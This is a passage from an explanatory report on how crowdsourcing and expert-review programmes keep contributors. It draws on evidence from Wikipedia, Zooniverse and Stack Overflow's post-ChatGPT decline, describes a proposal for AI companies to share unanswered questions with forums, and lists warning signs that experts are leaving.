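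Making rejection milder is not simple. In a randomised trial that Zhou and colleagues review, the best wording for a warning about a reversed edit depended on why the newcomer had joined. To help newcomers succeed, English Wikipedia introduced a process for reviewing their draft articles before publication, but the newcomers ended up producing less.

The timing of a message can matter as much as its wording. Segal, Gal and colleagues (2016), in *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing*, trained a system to predict when volunteers on Galaxy Zoo, a Zooniverse project, were about to stop. A message stressing the individual volunteer's helpfulness increased contributions when it arrived at the predicted moment, but not at a random time.

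Keeping more people can also be the wrong aim. *Research as Leisure* describes a randomised experiment on Zooniverse in which messages emphasised either what a task would achieve or the labour it needed. Both kinds of message reduced participation but improved the quality of contributions, apparently because people could better judge whether the task suited them. According to *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, the volunteers were anonymous and couldn't see one another's work, so they had little reason to take part to impress others. A clear description of a tedious rubric project may likewise drive some obstetricians away but improve the rubrics.

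Most programmes are too small to detect effects like Wikipedia's. A trial needs well over 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22%, but only about 200 in each to detect a rise from 80% to 90%. A programme with 400 obstetricians should therefore test a substantial change, such as guaranteed hours, and adopt small courtesies based on other people's evidence.

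### What happened to Stack Overflow

All this evidence concerns people who left while the work still needed doing. AI can also remove the work. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, new questions have almost disappeared. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these figures from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
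| --- | --- |
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database omits deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the older ones, so the real fall was probably steeper. The fall is also getting faster, with the monthly total dropping by 77% during 2025 and by another 77% in the first nine months of 2026.

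The total had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT's release, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014. Techzine reports that many users blame hostile moderators, and that the site's preference for a limited number of "high-quality" questions made it hard to attract new people. Wikipedia has had similar trouble with newcomers.

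The best evidence that ChatGPT then made things worse comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to these sites. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in the company's surveys rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

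It matters which contributors stopped. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced users, and no significant change in the quality of posts. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that people with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). The two studies used different samples and periods, so both could be right. Both found declines among experienced or high-reputation users, so the loss was not limited to beginners' questions.

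According to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community replied to such obituaries in October that the way people get knowledge has changed, but the knowledge itself has not been lost. That is fair for old answers, which AI systems can repeat. It is less convincing for a bug in software released last week, because someone has to fix it and publish the fix before anyone can repeat it.

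### When AI takes the easy work or the audience

Suppose a medical forum staffed by obstetricians receives 900 routine questions a month and 100 hard ones. People then start taking 95% of the routine questions and 20% of the hard ones to an AI system instead. The forum is left with 125 questions, a fall of 88%, but it still gets 80 of the 100 that needed an expert. Most of this is harmless substitution, since people get routine answers faster and the obstetricians save time. But if half the obstetricians then leave because the forum seems inactive, and those who remain answer only 40 hard questions a month instead of 80, the public loses 40 expert answers a month that AI did not replace. A programme should therefore sort work by difficulty before AI arrives, and afterwards track how many hard cases get a good answer.

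Easy work may also keep people interested. On Zooniverse's camera-trap projects, volunteers identify animals in photographs taken automatically in the wild, many of which show only grass. Willi and colleagues (2019) used a machine-learning model to handle some of one project's photographs, cutting the volunteers' work by 43% without reducing accuracy. But Bowyer and colleagues (2015), in *This Image Intentionally Left Blank*, found that volunteers on another project stayed longer when more of their images were empty. Finding an animal may be more exciting after many pictures of grass. Obstetricians paid by the hour may feel differently about blank images, but a day of only disputed, dangerous cases would be tiring. A programme could leave some easier cases in each batch and see whether people work for longer or make fewer mistakes.

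Beginners also need easy work, because open-source projects have traditionally found maintainers among users who first reported a bug, then fixed a small one, and gradually took on more. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) examines projects whose maintainers now write code with AI and refuse all code from outsiders, even code written without AI. In 2026, GitHub introduced settings that let any project refuse outside code. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) describes how AI makes plausible contributions easy to produce while maintainers still have to review them, which is the same problem curl had with bug reports.

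Closing a project to new contributors protects its current maintainers but may leave nobody to replace them. A medical programme has the same problem if AI writes every routine rubric, because junior doctors can no longer practise on them. The programme could still pay a few juniors to write routine rubrics and have a senior colleague comment on the results. These rubrics would cost more than AI-written ones, and the programme should count the difference as the cost of training future reviewers.

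AI has mainly threatened Wikipedia's readership. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the previous year. It attributed the drop to AI summaries, search engines that answer questions directly, and younger people's preference for social video. With fewer readers, there are fewer people who might start editing, and Zhang and Zhu's study of China's block of Wikipedia suggests that existing editors also care about having an audience.

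Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT has directly affected editing on Wikipedia. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) compared new, popular articles by how closely they resembled what ChatGPT would have written. After ChatGPT's release, viewing and editing both fell more for the similar articles. This looks more like substitution than a general loss of interest in Wikipedia. The fall in editing could still do harm later, because even an article that ChatGPT could have written needs someone to update it when the facts change.

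### A proposal for forums and AI companies to share questions

*From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) proposes that AI companies send forums the questions their models can't answer. The forums get interesting questions and visitors, and the companies get expert answers for training.

The forum and the AI company don't pay each other. Fono and colleagues argue that volunteers would resent a forum that sold their unpaid work, and that a forum dependent on an AI company's payments might start to serve the company's interests. Each week, the company chooses up to 100 questions from its list. It doesn't reveal the rest, because doing so would expose its model's weaknesses. The forum publishes up to 50 of the chosen questions and rejects any it doesn't like.

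The company wants the questions that are most unfamiliar to its model, while the forum wants questions that will attract readers. In data from five forums, these qualities were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of −0.064. A company that considers only its own interest will therefore submit many questions that the forum rejects. It does better by ranking questions by their value to it multiplied by the chance that the forum will accept them. A question worth 10 with a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected value of 1, while one worth 4 with a 60% chance has an expected value of 2.4, so the company should submit the second.

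Fono and colleagues simulated a year of this exchange using real questions and three small open models. They compared each side's benefit with the best it achieved when both revealed everything. For one of the models, the results were:

| How the company chose its questions | Company's share of the best result | Forum's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 16% | 37% |
| Most unfamiliar to the model | 50% | 31% |
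| Value multiplied by the chance of acceptance | 63% | 70% |

With the other two models, the last method gave the company 51–53% and the forum 59–62%. Accounting for the forum's preferences helped both sides in every case.

Nobody answered any questions in the simulation, though. It measured a question's benefit to the company by how low a probability the model assigned to its opening words, and its benefit to the forum by how many people had viewed it. But the model may assign a low probability to a question because it is badly written, and a question can have many viewers without any of them being able to answer it. The forums' experts would also need a reason to help. In Song's experiment, professionals were less willing to share their knowledge with an AI system than with colleagues, and the forums' experts would be working unpaid on the problems that still protect them from competition.

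AI companies may also hesitate to submit questions. If the answers are public, every rival can train on them, so each company would prefer that another submit the questions. Keeping the answers private for a few months would solve this but also remove much of the volunteers' reason to write them.

An expert programme can use the selection method without these difficulties, because it pays for the answers. It could offer its obstetricians 100 cases on which the model is uncertain and let them choose 50. It would have to pay extra for important cases that nobody picks, since the most dangerous cases may also be the most tedious.

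### Signs that good experts are leaving

Falling time per task is the hardest sign to interpret. The most active Zooniverse volunteers spent on average 14% less time on each item than the others, and they became faster with practice. An obstetrician who writes a rubric in 50 minutes instead of an hour has probably also improved with practice. If she suddenly takes 15 minutes, she may have lost interest or started copying from an AI system. Her results on planted errors, or a short conversation about one of the cases, can help distinguish between these explanations.

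Other signs have more than one explanation as well:

| Sign | Possible harmless reason | What to do if the reason is not harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less of last month's work came from people who are still active | A large project ended | Call the most productive people who left and fix what they have in common |
| New cohorts leave sooner than earlier ones | Recruitment reached people who only wanted a trial | Check the first task, its real hourly pay and how reviewers reject work |
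| Gaps between an expert's visits grow | Holidays or a busy clinic | Ask about her workload and offer fewer or more predictable hours |
| Hard cases stay in the queue | The cases became harder | Raise the price of those cases and recruit for the missing specialty |
| Only one person covers a specialty | The programme rarely needs it | Find a second person before it does |
| Fewer experts ask questions | They know the work better | Check how many earlier questions went unanswered |

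A programme can automatically flag experts who may be about to leave. *When expertise gone missing* (2021) tried to use changes in activity to identify productive Wikipedia editors at risk of leaving. But such predictions will include many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 200 obstetricians are about to leave, and the system identifies 14 of them but also flags 18 people who would have stayed. Sending all 32 a friendly message would cost very little, but giving each a $200 bonus would cost $6,400, more than half of it spent on people who weren't leaving. Some experts would also reduce their activity to get the bonus once they worked out what triggered it.

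That money is more safely spent on conditions that everyone shares, such as steady hours and quick answers, with individual offers kept for people whose circumstances have changed. When someone leaves, the programme should ask her why in a single open question, as Miller and colleagues did, and whether it may contact her again. Inviting back an obstetrician who left for a demanding job costs less than recruiting a stranger for $500, and she already knows how to write a good rubric.
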